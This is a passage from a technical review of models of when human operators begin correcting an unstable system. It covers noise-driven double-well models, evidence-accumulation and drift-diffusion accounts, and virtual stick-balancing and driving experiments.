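The regular force pulls ξ downhill. The random force has a strength of √(εH), so it grows with the ball's height H. An operator waiting beside an upright stick is at height 0 and feels no noise, and neither does one who is acting on a very large lean. Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky chose this form so that uncertainty would be low in clear situations and high in ambiguous ones. At a lean of θs, both valleys lie at height 0.5, so there is noise whether the operator is waiting or acting. However, the equation makes the noise even greater for an operator who is still waiting when the lean is far beyond θs. "Ambiguity" describes this case only loosely, though the extra noise seems reasonable if it represents growing unease.

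### When noise behaves like a threshold

Two parameters govern the timing. τξ sets how quickly the operator's state responds to a change in the landscape, and only its size relative to the stick's τ matters. ε sets the strength of the noise, so the state jumps between the valleys more often when ε is larger.

Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky simulated nine combinations, with τξ/τ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 and ε at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. When switching was fastest, the distribution of action points was close to a bell curve, as it would be with an ordinary noisy threshold. At the middle speed, weak noise made the distribution lopsided, with a roughly exponential tail. At the slowest speed, the tail changed from exponential to a power law as the noise got weaker. When weak noise was combined with slow switching, the simulated operator could not react in time, and Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky note that a real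 stick would keep falling.

The hazard rate may explain why, although this explanation is this reference's own. As the table shows, most of the change in the landscape has happened by the time the lean reaches two or three times θs, so the hazard can rise little further beyond that. If ξ switches quickly, the hazard rises from negligible to overwhelming over a narrow range of leans, well before it levels off, and the operator appears to have a threshold. If ξ switches slowly, the stick often leans past this range while the operator is still waiting. The hazard is then nearly constant, and a constant hazard gives a power law.

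So the two families of models converge when switching is fast. Zgonnikov and colleagues call the mechanism threshold-based, with a threshold that varies at random, in their conference paper on the double-well model, but in their article on the Ω(v) model they state that control onset is driven by noise and not by a threshold. The disagreement is partly about words, but an experiment can establish how wide a range of leans an operator might act over.

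The double-well model can produce a bell curve, an exponential tail or a power law, so it is hard to refute from the shape of the distribution alone. However, its simulated action points differ from human ones near upright. Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky suggest that the operator's switching may speed up as the stick approaches upright, which would allow finer control there. That change might repair the fit, but it would make the model even more flexible.

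### Noise in the decision and noise in the correction

An older theory also gives noise a useful role in balancing, but as random variation in the strength of the feedback. Cabrera and Milton (2002), in *On-Off Intermittency in a Human Balancing Task*, filmed people balancing a stick on a fingertip and found that more than 98 percent of the corrective movements were fast compared with the measured reaction delay. Feedback with that delay seemed too slow to explain such quick control. They proposed that the random variation helps to keep the stick up.

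Hosaka, Ohira and colleagues (2006), in *Balancing with Noise and Delay*, write the model as

m·d²θ/dt² + γ·dθ/dt + κθ = (r0 + noise)·θ(t − Δ).

The left side contains the stick's inertia, friction and a term for the force on it. The right side is the operator's feedback, which depends on the lean one delay Δ earlier. The strength of this feedback, or gain, is r0 plus noise. A stability boundary separates the gains at which the stick settles upright from those at which it falls. If r0 is close to this boundary, noise pushes the gain back and forth across it, so the lean alternately grows and shrinks. A stick that would fall with a steady gain may then stay up much longer, an effect called *noise-induced stabilisation*.

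Simulations support the basic idea. *Instability and Information* (2015) applies noisy, delayed feedback to a stick without inertia and reports that noise in the gain can lengthen the time before the stick tips past horizontal. The model's parameters must be carefully adjusted to produce fluctuations like those of real stick balancing, which raises the question of whether people are tuned so finely. Hosaka and colleagues think people may even be tuned slightly to the unstable side of the boundary, where the stick would fall without noise. They cite a virtual balancing task with no stable position, in which people's movements show the same statistical patterns as with a real stick.

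Hosaka and colleagues' own simulation is less convincing. A "walker" takes random steps along a line, with a bias away from the centre that depends on where it was some time ago. With the best delay, it takes about 1.7 times as long to reach a distant limit as with no delay. But the formula they fitted puts the best delay at about one and a half times the journey time without delay, so for most of the journey the walker is responding to where it was during an unbiased warm-up period before the start. They acknowledge that this starting history might explain the effect.

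There is better experimental evidence that shaking helps, though not that noisy gain is the reason. In *Balancing with Vibration* (2009), Milton, Ohira and colleagues had people balance a stick while standing on a vibrating platform. Vertical vibration at 15 to 50 cycles per second significantly lengthened the average balancing time in 19 of 21 experiments, typically to about double. A platform that produced no detectable vertical vibration at the fingertip made no difference. Reactions did not get faster, but the swings between fingertip and stick got smaller. Milton and colleagues explain this with a threshold model they call "drift and act", in which the operator corrects only when the stick leaves a safe region, and smaller swings keep the stick further from the edge of that region.

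They also borrow a theory of how particles escape from a potential well, the same physics that underlies the double-well model. Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky use "escape" to mean that the operator stops waiting, whereas Milton and colleagues use it to mean that the stick falls.

Noise also plays a different role in each theory. In the model of Cabrera and Milton, feedback is always on and noise changes its strength, so the operator is never passive and control has no onset. In the models of Zgonnikov and colleagues, noise is part of the decision to begin correcting. Zgonnikov and colleagues compare this noise to the random switching in how people see an ambiguous picture, and state that it does not represent faulty senses or unsteady muscles. In both theories, the stick would fall without noise. Only decision noise is relevant to when a supervisor intervenes, because a supervisor who is not applying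 any correction has no feedback for noise to strengthen or weaken.

### What the noise stands for

The main objection to noise-driven models is that they describe the timing of control onset without explaining it. Zgonnikov and Markkula (2019) make this criticism in *Evidence accumulation account of human operators' decisions in intermittent control*, although Zgonnikov had helped develop the models. They argue that the models reproduce the randomness of people's behaviour but give no insight into the mental and physiological processes that cause it. Neither ξ nor the landscape H has a known counterpart in the brain. Zgonnikov and Markkula prefer models in which the operator accumulates evidence, partly because brain recordings show activity that resembles such accumulation.

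In the 2014 paper, Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky aimed to describe the combined effect of the many influences on an operator without identifying each one. They defended this approach by arguing that the brain is a system of very many interacting cells, and that a few variables can sometimes describe the large-scale behaviour of such a system. Researchers have used double-well models in this way to study the perception of ambiguous images, the classification of speech sounds and risky choices.

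The model is reasonable as a summary of data. An engineer can use a fitted hazard to estimate how often operators act too late on a familiar system without knowing what produces the hazard. Not knowing this matters when something changes, such as the display or the operator's workload, because the model does not specify which parameter should change or in which direction.

In *Noise-induced phase transition in the model of human virtual stick balancing*, Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky (2016) tried to explain why the distribution of operators' action points changed with what they could see. When people could see only the angle of the stick, the distribution had an exponential tail. When they could also see how far the stick's tip had moved sideways from the mouse cursor, it looked more like a power law. Lowering the noise parameter ε from 0.03 to 0.02, with everything else held constant, reproduced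 the difference. But Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky chose these values after seeing the data, and they leave the physiological basis open. It is not obvious why extra visual information should reduce the noise in a decision, or why less noise should produce a heavier tail. In their 2014 paper, the same researchers had also used an ε of 0.02, with otherwise identical settings, to fit data they described as exponential, so the two shapes may be hard to tell apart in practice.

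Zgonnikov and Markkula raise the possibility that the double-well model and evidence accumulation are equivalent under some conditions. If so, the double-well model would be a compact description of a process that evidence accumulation describes in more detail.

In *Stochastic Description of Dynamical Traps in Human Control*, Lubashevskiy, Lubashevsky and Gusein-zade (2025) describe the earlier double-well model as a first step. Their model, the most recent version, keeps the two wells but changes the noise. Written in the same symbols, its potential is the earlier one multiplied by √3. The noise always pushes the operator away from the current state and towards the other one, so the state stays between "wait" and "act". The noise is also correlated over short times, so an operator can change their mind partway through a switch.

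To test the model, Lubashevskiy and colleagues made the error rise and fall in a regular cycle and recorded when the simulated operator switched between waiting and acting. The error peaked at twice its characteristic value in every cycle, so an operator who responded without delay at any threshold below that peak would have responded every time. The simulated operator let many peaks pass when the cycle was fast and switched more often when it was three times slower. The intervals between switches followed an exponential distribution, apart from peaks in the distribution that reflect the cycle. Lubashevskiy and colleagues say that exponential distributions are common in human control, but they did not fit the model to new human data. The error followed a fixed cycle that the operator's actions could not change, so the simulation does not show what distribution of action points the new model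 would produce with a falling stick.

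## Theory: operators who accumulate evidence before acting

A single glance at a leaning stick or a drifting car can mislead because the senses are noisy. Adding up evidence from several glances is more reliable, since random errors partly cancel while a real deviation keeps adding in the same direction. In evidence accumulation models of control onset, the operator sums noisy evidence of a need to act and acts when the sum reaches a bound.

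The idea that operators accumulate evidence before acting comes from laboratory research on simple decisions, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. In monkeys making such judgements, some brain cells fire faster as the evidence builds up. In *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues (2021) recorded a brain signal that other researchers link to accumulation in people detecting a collision threat. The signal appeared before the response, but later than in earlier studies, so it may reflect a second stage of processing.

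### The drift-diffusion equation

The best-known accumulation model is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 in a theory of memory. Zgonnikov and Markkula write it as

dx = A·dt + c·ξ·√dt.

Here x is the evidence so far, which starts at zero. The drift A is the strength of the evidence, c is the strength of the noise, and ξ is a new random number drawn from a bell curve at every instant. The operator acts when x reaches the bound b. The drift's contribution to x grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only in proportion to the square root of time, so x becomes more reliable the longer the operator waits.

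When the drift is constant, the average time to reach the bound is b/A and the standard deviation is c·√(b/A³). With b at 1 and c at 0.5, a drift of 1 per second gives an average of 1 second and a standard deviation of 0.5. Doubling the drift cuts the average to 0.5 seconds and the standard deviation to 0.18, so people respond sooner and more consistently when the evidence is clearer. The distribution of times has a long right tail in both cases.

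*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 publications on traffic, distinguishes models with one bound from models with two. A model with two bounds predicts both when a person responds and which of two responses they choose, such as crossing or waiting. One bound is enough if the model only has to predict when the person will act. Most models of single decisions also add a *non-decision time* for seeing the situation and moving the hand or foot.

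### A threshold on the sum

Zgonnikov and Markkula apply the equation to the treacle stick by letting the drift equal the control error, A = θ. They studied the model by simulation, but without noise, the integral from the simplest noise-driven model gives the solution directly, with b in degree-seconds:

x = ∫θ dt = τ(θ − θ0), so x reaches b when θ = θ0 + b/τ.

On a given stick, this operator always acts once the lean has grown by a fixed amount since the start of the wait. With a bound of 2 degree-seconds, that amount is 2.9 degrees on the slow stick and 6.7 degrees on the fast one. If the lean starts at 1 degree, the operator acts at 3.9 degrees on the slow stick and 7.7 degrees on the fast one. An operator with a fixed threshold and no delay would act at the same lean on both sticks.

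The starting lean therefore carries over into the action point. If falls start from many different leans, the action points will vary even when the operator is perfectly consistent. This may be why Zgonnikov and Markkula's simulations matched human action points only when the starting leans varied as people's do.

The model is both a threshold model and a stochastic one. It has a fixed limit, but the limit applies to the accumulated evidence rather than to the error itself. Two operators looking at the same 3-degree lean may therefore not be equally close to acting if one has watched it grow slowly and the other has just seen it appear. Noise also enters the sum at every instant, so the same fall can trigger action at different points.

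How stochastic this version is depends on c and b. It matched the human data best with c = 0.8 and b = 0.6, with leans measured in standard deviations and time in units of τ. With these values, noise alone would carry the sum to the bound within 1.24τ half the time. An operator looking at a perfectly upright fast stick would have an even chance of starting an unnecessary correction within 0.4 seconds, which puts this version close to the noise-driven models. Zgonnikov and Markkula took the values from a coarse grid and did not try to estimate them precisely, so the exact figures matter little.

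### Small errors for long, large errors briefly

Suppose a driver acts when the car's sideways error, added up over time, reaches 0.5 metre-seconds, with no noise or delay. If the car sits 10 centimetres off its line, the driver acts after 5 seconds. If the car is suddenly 1 metre off, the driver acts after half a second. The accumulated evidence is the same in both cases, but the error at which the driver acts differs by a factor of ten. A driver with an ordinary threshold of 75 centimetres would never correct the first error and would correct the second at once.

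Now let the error E grow from zero at a steady rate g. The sum after time t is gt²/2, so the driver acts at

t = √(2b/g), when E = √(2bg).

At a drift of 0.25 metres per second, control onset comes after 2 seconds, when the car is 0.5 metres off its line. At 1 metre per second, it comes after 1 second, when the car is 1 metre off. A driver with a threshold of 0.5 metres would also respond after 2 seconds in the slow drift, but after only half a second in the fast one. An engineer who measured drivers in slow drifts and assumed a threshold would therefore expect them to respond to the fast drift in half the time they actually take.

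*Steering is initiated based on error accumulation* (Goodridge, Mole and colleagues, 2022) derives a second test from the error already present when the driver first sees it. In the slow drift above, a driver with a threshold of 75 centimetres waits 3 seconds from a starting error of zero, 2 seconds from 25 centimetres and 1 second from 50 centimetres, so each extra 25 centimetres shortens the wait by one second. The accumulating driver waits 2, 1.24 and 0.83 seconds, so the first 25 centimetres shorten the wait by about 0.8 seconds and the next 25 by only about 0.4. The error at which the accumulating driver acts also rises, from 50 to 56 to 71 centimetres, whereas the threshold driver always acts at 75.

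Goodridge and colleagues add that accumulation may be only one of several strategies. Their task had no penalty for straying from the line, but on a narrow lane a driver might adopt a fixed limit that the car must not cross.

The rule that small errors eventually trigger a correction also holds only if the accumulator keeps all past evidence. Bontje and colleagues count at least seven models in which old evidence leaks away. With a leak rate λ, the sum x follows dx/dt = E − λx, so a constant error E can raise it no higher than E/λ. If λ is 0.5 per second and the bound is still 0.5 metre-seconds, a constant error below 25 centimetres won't trigger a correction unless noise pushes the sum over the bound. A leaky accumulator therefore has a dead zone much like a threshold operator's, and the faster the leak, the more closely it resembles a threshold on the error.

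### Accumulating what the last correction does not explain

In the steering framework of Markkula and colleagues, the driver accumulates only the part of the error that earlier corrections do not account for. An operator who kept summing all the visible error after a correction would soon correct the same error twice because of the reaction delay.

The process starts with a perceived error P, which stands for how much the steering needs to change. For a car, it combines the direction of a point on the road a quarter of a second ahead, the speed at which that point moves sideways in the driver's view, and the same sideways speed for a point 2 seconds ahead. The driver also has a prediction P̂ of how this error should shrink as a result of corrections already under way. The difference between the two, e = P − P̂, is the prediction error, and it feeds the accumulator:

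dx/dt = k·e + noise.

The gain k sets how fast evidence builds up. The evidence, x, has a bound at +1 for steering one way and at −1 for the other. When x reaches either bound, it returns to zero and the driver makes a single stepwise adjustment in proportion to the prediction error at that moment, with some inaccuracy. The wheel turns smoothly to its new position in about 0.4 seconds. The driver does not revise the step midway but can start another on top of it.

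Markkula and colleagues illustrate the timing with a simpler task, in which a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a target. At time zero the target jumps by 1 unit, and the model has no noise:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | The error reaches the accumulator after a perceptual delay |
| 0.10 s | With k at 20, the sum reaches 1; the person commits to a step of 1 unit, and the predicted error jumps to 1 |
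| 0.20 s | The hand starts to move after a motor delay |
| 0.25 s | The first effect of the movement becomes visible, and the predicted error starts to fall |
| 0.65 s | The predicted error reaches zero |

Between 0.10 and 0.65 seconds the cursor is visibly off target, but the prediction matches what the person sees, so no evidence accumulates and no second step follows. If the target moved again or the hand fell short, the two would no longer match, and evidence would start accumulating again.

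Gawthrop and colleagues assume a threshold and a refractory period in their event-driven model. Accumulation produces the effects of both, so a model based on it doesn't need either assumption. The accumulated evidence takes time to build up again after each correction, which creates a pause, and corrections tend to start at a typical size of error. The pause and the typical error both change with the task, which might explain why researchers have struggled to find one refractory period or one threshold that fits every case.

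The framework also implies that long pauses should come before small corrections, because evidence from a small error takes longer to reach the bound. This pattern alone is weak evidence for accumulation because, as Markkula and colleagues point out, a noisy threshold can also produce it. When the error is small, it takes longer for a large enough burst of noise to occur. They base their case for accumulation on how well the model fits pauses and corrections together, and they call the result tentative.

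For a passive operator, the prediction is zero and the framework reduces to summing the control error, as in the stick model. A supervisor may also expect the automation to remove the error. If that expectation counts as part of the prediction, evidence will build up more slowly than for the same error under manual control, and the supervisor will act later.

### Why a response comes late

Unlike noise-driven models, accumulation models distinguish three reasons for a late response. The evidence may build up slowly, the operator may require a lot of it, or seeing and moving may take a long time. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation* that each cause needs its own remedy. Better visual cues might help a driver who is slow to take in the scene, while one who is too cautious about intervening might need training.

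Sheng and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to the takeovers of 64 drivers in a simulator, who each faced eight situations that varied in speed, lighting and visual flow. These conditions affected the drift. Experienced drivers had higher bounds than novices, which means they required more evidence before taking over. Drivers who thought the automation was less reliable had shorter non-decision times, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to closer monitoring.

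However, the model assigned each kind of influence to one component in advance. It linked reliability to non-decision time, for example, so the fit cannot rule out that distrustful drivers also lower their bounds. Bontje and colleagues warn more generally that drift, bound and non-decision time can compensate for one another in a fit. A low bound with weak evidence may produce almost the same response times as a high bound with strong evidence.

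### What the rival accounts predict

The table compares five accounts. The second column assumes a treacle stick that starts at a lean of θ0. The last two columns assume an error that grows steadily from zero, and show the effect of doubling its growth rate. The entries follow from the equations, and the accumulation entries leave out noise except where stated.

| Account | Action points on a falling stick | Action point when the error grows twice as fast | Time to control onset when the error grows twice as fast |
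|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold θc | All at θc, or a bell curve if the threshold varies between falls | Unchanged | Halves |
| Threshold with variable delay | Lognormal if the delay is normally distributed, with almost none below θc | Rises, but less than doubles | Falls, but by less than half |
| Fixed reaction time | The starting lean multiplied by a constant | Doubles | Unchanged |
| Hazard rate proportional to the error | Exponential, starting at θ0 | Rises by 41 percent on average | Falls by 29 percent on average |
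| Accumulation | The starting lean plus a fixed amount, spread out by noise | Rises by 41 percent | Falls by 29 percent |

If operators act at a larger error when the error grows faster, they cannot be using a fixed threshold without delay, but this does not establish that they accumulate evidence. A driver with a threshold of 33 centimetres and a delay of two-thirds of a second would respond to both of the earlier drifts at the same times as the accumulating driver, after 2 seconds in the slow one and 1 second in the fast one. A third drift, at about 6 centimetres per second, would distinguish them. The accumulating driver would act after 4 seconds, 25 centimetres off the line, and the threshold driver after 6 seconds, 37.5 centimetres off. An experiment therefore needs at least three rates of growth or an independent measure of the delay. Goodridge and colleagues take the second approach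 and assume a motor delay of 0.15 seconds, which adds only 15 centimetres to the error at which the driver acts, even at 1 metre per second.

The hazard and accumulation rows have the same entries in the last two columns because a hazard of kθ leads to action when ∫kθ dt reaches a number drawn at random from an exponential distribution. A noise-driven operator of this kind is therefore equivalent to a noise-free accumulator whose bound changes at random before every wait. The 41 percent also depends on how steeply the hazard rises with the error. The figure is roughly 52 percent for the model of Zgonnikov and colleagues, in which the wait shortens with the 2/3 power of the lean. A constant hazard makes the average action point double, as a fixed reaction time does.

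The spread of responses is more useful for separating these two models. If the hazard is proportional to a steadily growing error, the standard deviation of the time to control onset is always 52 percent of the average. A much narrower spread would be evidence against that hazard model and would fit an accumulator with weak noise. Very early responses also help, because an operator following the hazard model may act immediately if the error is visible at the start, while an accumulator needs time to reach its bound. If the accumulator is very noisy, though, action points may not be enough to distinguish the two models.

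Among the publications that Bontje and colleagues reviewed, seven compare accumulation with a fixed threshold. Five favour accumulation, one finds it a partial improvement, and one, on pedestrians, favours the threshold. The five are not fully independent, since two use the same data and the other three share an author with the review. Only three of the five fitted both models to the same data. The review excluded takeovers from automation, so none of the seven tested an operator supervising an automated system.

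## Laboratory experiments: balancing a virtual stick

In 2014, Zgonnikov and colleagues published an experiment on when people begin to correct an unstable system. Participants balanced a virtual stick that fell as if through a thick liquid. Researchers have since fitted three stochastic models to the data.

Ten people took part, six men and four women, with a median age of 26. Three had practised the task in preliminary experiments, and the other seven had never balanced a stick, real or virtual. Each participant sat about 70 centimetres from a screen that showed a 10-centimetre stick hinged to a cart, and moved the cart sideways with a mouse to keep the stick upright. If the stick fell, the computer stood it up again at a small random angle and the participant clicked a button to continue. Everyone began with the slow stick, which was meant to be easy and even boring, and moved on to the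 fast one, which demanded steady concentration. Each condition had a minute of practice and three five-minute trials, with three-minute rests in between.

The paper's remark that a higher τ makes the stick fall faster is wrong, and it also appears in the journal version by Zgonnikov and colleagues. In the appendix to that version, they derive τ as friction times length divided by weight, so more friction means a larger τ and a slower fall. The paper gives no unit for its τ settings of 0.7 and 0.3, but the formula yields a time, and Suzuki and colleagues, who used the same task, give τ in seconds. If τ is in seconds, a stick that starts 2 degrees from upright reaches the horizontal in about 1.2 seconds on the fast setting (0.3) and 2.8 seconds on the slow one (0.7). The fast stick also turned 2.5 times as far for the same movement of the cart, so the two conditions differ in more than the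 speed of the fall.

### Falls and pauses

Participants never dropped the slow stick in a combined 150 minutes of balancing, but they dropped the fast stick about 470 times in the same amount of time. Their skill varied greatly. The table lists them from most to least skilled, with their original numbers. "At rest" is the share of time the mouse was still.

| Participant | Age | Falls per minute, fast stick | At rest, fast stick | At rest, slow stick |
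|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.00 | 42% | 62% |
| 3 | 25 | 0.93 | 25% | 45% |
| 8 | 29 | 0.93 | 36% | 56% |
| 2 | 21 | 1.87 | 22% | 48% |
| 7 | 27 | 2.73 | 35% | 59% |
| 5 | 20 | 3.67 | 10% | 16% |
| 10 | 21 | 4.27 | 25% | 37% |
| 9 | 58 | 4.93 | 31% | 43% |
| 6 | 58 | 5.73 | 31% | 46% |
| 4 | 61 | 6.40 | 31% | 59% |

On average, the mouse was still 29 percent of the time with the fast stick and 47 percent with the slow one. Participant 5 hardly paused, so intermittent control is common but not universal. With the fast stick, Zgonnikov and colleagues found no relationship between how much participants paused and how often they let the stick fall.

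The stick fell more often for older participants, with a correlation of 0.755. This result depends entirely on the three people over 55. Among the seven under 30, the stick fell slightly less often for the older ones. None of the three over 55 had tried the task before, so inexperience may explain some of the difference.

### Where the corrections began

Zgonnikov and colleagues recorded an action point each time the mouse started moving from rest. They divided each action point by the standard deviation of that participant's stick angle to compare people whose sticks swung by very different amounts. The paper shows action points only for the fast stick, so they can't be compared across two speeds, which would be a sharper test.

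The five most skilled participants had two peaks in their distribution of action points, one on each side of upright. The five least skilled had a single peak at upright. Zgonnikov and colleagues infer that the less skilled tried to correct every lean they noticed, while the more skilled often ignored leans they could see but considered small. If so, when a person acts depends on their strategy rather than the limits of their eyesight.

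Other differences between the groups complicate this reading. All three people with earlier practice were in the skilled group, and all three over 55 were in the other one. The scaling also matters because the stick's standard deviation was 4 to 14 degrees in the skilled group and 16 to 22 degrees in the other, so a dead zone of the same size in degrees would look almost twice as wide in the skilled group's plot.

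The detection method may also have added false action points near upright in the 2014 data, which could have partly filled in any dip there. Any mouse movement counted as control onset, so a twitch too small to affect the stick would have registered, and so might a hand that stopped for an instant while reversing direction. Suzuki and colleagues later ignored very slow mouse movements to exclude involuntary ones.

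The two groups looked alike away from upright. In both, the frequency of large action points fell roughly exponentially with the angle of lean. People sometimes let the stick lean several standard deviations before they moved.

### Does an exponential tail rule out a threshold?

Zgonnikov and colleagues argue that it does, because they expect a noisy threshold to produce a normal distribution of action points.

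The curve they plot for comparison does not quite match this argument, because it is half of a normal distribution centred on zero, where an operator with a threshold should act least often. A curve centred on a plausible threshold would extend further to the right. But any normal distribution eventually falls off faster than an exponential one, so the data still count against a threshold blurred only by normally distributed noise.

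However, a variable reaction delay can also give a threshold operator a long tail. Imprecise corrections are another possible cause, and the experiment produced good evidence of them. Participants seldom brought the stick exactly upright. After a moderate miss, they usually stopped moving for a while, even when the stick was still visibly leaning, so many waits began with the lean already large.

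A hypothetical operator has a fixed threshold of 3 degrees on the fast stick and always starts moving 0.2 seconds after the lean reaches it. If the lean is already past 3 degrees when the last correction ends, the 0.2 seconds run from that moment. The lean roughly doubles in that time. If the leans left over from earlier corrections are exponentially distributed with an average of 3 degrees, about 63 percent of the waits between corrections would start below the threshold, and all of these would end with an action point of 5.8 degrees. In the rest, the action point would be about twice the starting lean, so the tail of the distribution would be exactly exponential. About 3 percent of all action points would exceed 20 degrees. A normal distribution with the same average and spread would have only 0.4 percent above 20 degrees.

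This operator makes no random decisions. Real delays vary, so the action points clustered at 5.8 degrees would spread out, but there would still be few small ones, much as in the skilled group. To match the less skilled group, the threshold would have to be very low. An operator who responds to every visible lean after the same delay magnifies the lean left by the last correction, so the action points have the same distribution as those leftover leans, on a larger scale. Zgonnikov and colleagues describe the less skilled participants in a similar way.

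None of this shows that people used a threshold. The noise-driven account also explains the tail, without any special assumption about how corrections end. But the tail alone is weak evidence for favoring one account over the other, because imprecise corrections and variable delays could produce much of it whichever account is right.

### Three models, one curve

The noise-driven model in the 2014 paper, in which random twitches release a resting hand, reproduced the exponential tail whether its corrections lasted half as long as τ or three times as long, so the result did not depend on fine-tuning. But the model produced too few action points near upright. Zgonnikov and colleagues attribute this to the way they modelled the corrections, which rarely brought the simulated stick close to upright. The double-well model of Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky also reproduced the tail but produced too few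 action points near upright.

Zgonnikov and Markkula tested the drift-diffusion model on the same data. They simulated 1,000 waits for each combination of the noise strength c and the bound b. At first they started every wait from a lean of 0.5 standard deviations, and no combination fit the data. They then drew the starting leans from those recorded in the experiment, and the model matched the human action points well.

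The first result is a weak test of evidence accumulation. The lean can only grow until someone moves the cart, so a wait that starts at 0.5 cannot end with an action point below 0.5. Averaged over the ten participants, human action points were most common near zero. A threshold model or a noise-driven model starting at 0.5 would also have failed to match them.

The second result suggests that much of the spread in action points is already present when the wait begins. Zgonnikov and Markkula report that the starting leans were also exponentially distributed, but more narrowly than the action points. How well a model fits near upright therefore depends mostly on how the previous correction ended. The three models differ there because the two noise-driven models had to generate their own starting leans and generated the small ones inaccurately, whereas the accumulation model used starting leans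 from the data.

The rest of the spread arises during the wait, but its cause is unclear. In the best-fitting version of the accumulation model, the noise is strong relative to the bound, so the length of the wait varies a lot. A threshold model with a variable delay would also make the wait vary, but Zgonnikov and Markkula did not test a threshold model with the same realistic starting leans. Until someone does, their fit shows only that accumulation is sufficient to explain the action points, not that it is necessary.

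Taking the starting leans from the data also hides a feedback loop. A large action point requires a large correction, which may well have a larger error and leave a larger lean at the start of the next wait. Part of the spread in the starting leans may therefore come from the decisions the model is supposed to explain, and simulating single waits cannot separate cause from effect.

The target for all three models was the average distribution across ten people. Zgonnikov and Markkula treat that distribution as universal once the angles are scaled, but the 2014 paper describes the most and least skilled participants as "markedly different". A model can match the average of a one-peaked and a two-peaked distribution without matching any individual. The researchers also chose the parameters after seeing the human data, and did not predict the action points of new people or a new stick.

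### How much response delays vary

For variable delay to make the threshold model viable, the delays have to vary enough. Suzuki and colleagues measured them by hiding the stick at first. With τ at 0.5 seconds, the stick started half a degree from upright and came into view at 5 degrees, a little over a second later. Eight male students had to start correcting as soon as they saw it. The stick could appear on either side in one condition and always appeared on the right in the other. Each student completed 300 recorded trials per condition.

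The average delay was 0.35 seconds when the side was unpredictable and 0.28 seconds when it was predictable. All eight students were slower in the unpredictable case, and the difference in averages suggests that choosing a direction takes about 0.07 seconds.

In the second experiment, ten students, some of whom had taken part in the first, completed 400 trials per condition. This time the mouse had no effect while the stick was hidden, so Suzuki and colleagues could record movements that came too early. They also added a condition in which the stick was visible throughout but could not be controlled until it leaned 10 degrees. In that condition, participants anticipated gaining control and started moving an average of 0.13 seconds before the mouse began to work. Judging by their averages, eight of the ten were early more often than late.

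This condition is the most similar to the 2014 experiment, in which people could watch the stick all the time. It also produced more variable timing, with a typical standard deviation within one person of 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds when the stick appeared on an unpredictable side. Four of the ten participants had standard deviations above the 0.24 seconds or so that a threshold operator would need to produce what looks like an exponential tail on the fast stick. Anticipation would also help to explain small action points, because someone who moves 0.3 seconds before the fast stick reaches the threshold acts at little more than a third of the threshold angle.

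These figures probably exaggerate how much timing varies in ordinary balancing. Moving too early had no effect on the stick, because the mouse was disconnected. Some of the variation also came from gradual changes over hundreds of trials. Three students responded earlier and earlier as they learned how the stick moved, and two others drifted back and forth, perhaps because they kept changing strategy. The students were also timing their response to an angle the experimenters had chosen, so the experiment could not show whether people set such an angle for themselves.

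Suzuki and colleagues conclude instead that the start of control is essentially probabilistic, and they want new mathematics to replace models with a fixed delay. Their results rule out a fixed delay, and almost none of the individual delay distributions were normal, so the lognormal curve is also only an approximation. But a widely varying delay makes it harder to tell from action points alone whether the decision behind them was random.

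### Experiments that build a threshold in

Researchers who study real sticks more often assume a threshold than test for one. *Pole balancing on the fingertip*, for example, builds a sensory dead zone into a controller that predicts the stick's movement. Nagy and colleagues' linear-track study of 25 beginners and six practised people compared two models of control. In one, the person responds to the stick's position and speed from one reaction delay earlier, while in the other, the person predicts where the stick is now. Both models included thresholds for the stick's angle and angular velocity.

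For each person, they adjusted seven quantities, including the two thresholds and the delay, until the simulated movement matched the recording on six summary measures, such as the standard deviation of the stick's angle. The model without prediction fitted better, with delays of 170 to 230 milliseconds. The six measures did not include action points, and the comparison did not include a noise-driven or accumulation model. The good fit therefore shows that a threshold is compatible with how people move, but not that it explains their movement better than the alternatives.

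The method also does not measure an individual's threshold precisely. Nagy and colleagues checked it on 31 simulated recordings with known settings. It estimated an angle threshold of 0.041 degrees as 0.066 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.037. Its estimates of the velocity threshold averaged close to the true value of 0.25 degrees per second, but had a standard deviation of 0.21. Their finding that practised people have a lower velocity threshold depends on averages, and one of the two groups had only six members.

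The fitted angle thresholds of around 0.05 degrees are also only two or three times the finest angle the eye can resolve, so a person with such a threshold would start correcting a lean almost as soon as they could see it. These thresholds describe what people can sense, whereas participants in the study by Zgonnikov and colleagues left leans of many degrees uncorrected. The two studies can both be right because they measure different things.

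Balancing does not always produce heavy-tailed statistics. According to *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart*, highly skilled people who balance a stick on a fingertip produce sudden changes of speed far more often than a normal distribution would predict, and the intervals between their corrections follow a power law. Nagy and colleagues looked for power laws in the frequency spectrum of the stick's movement on the rail and found none in the two recordings they show, one from a beginner and one from a practised participant. The measures differ, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat the exponential tail found with one virtual stick as a general law of human control.

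### How well people judge a lean

Perhaps people have a threshold but misjudge the angle so badly that their action points vary widely. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, provide a rough check on this idea. They asked 27 beginners to balance a virtual stick that had inertia, and searched for the shortest stick each person could keep within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds. Shorter sticks are harder to balance because they fall faster. They then added delays of 50 to 300 milliseconds between the mouse and the stick, and repeated the search for each delay.

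For an operator who corrects continuously with a total delay T, the theoretical minimum length is

L = ¾gT²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The average reaction delay was 0.27 seconds and the computer added another 0.12, so a perfectly accurate operator could manage a stick of about 1.1 metres. With an extra delay of 0.3 seconds, the minimum rises to 3.5 metres.

The participants needed longer sticks than this, but for 21 of the 27 the length rose with the square of the delay, much as the theory predicts. Kovacs and colleagues used the difference between the actual and theoretical lengths to estimate how inaccurate people are. The error would be at most 14 percent on average if it were all in responding to the angle, or 40 percent if it were all in responding to the angular velocity. Individual limits ranged from 3 to 28 percent for angle and from 17 to 58 percent for angular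 velocity. These figures include both misperception and inaccurate hand movements.

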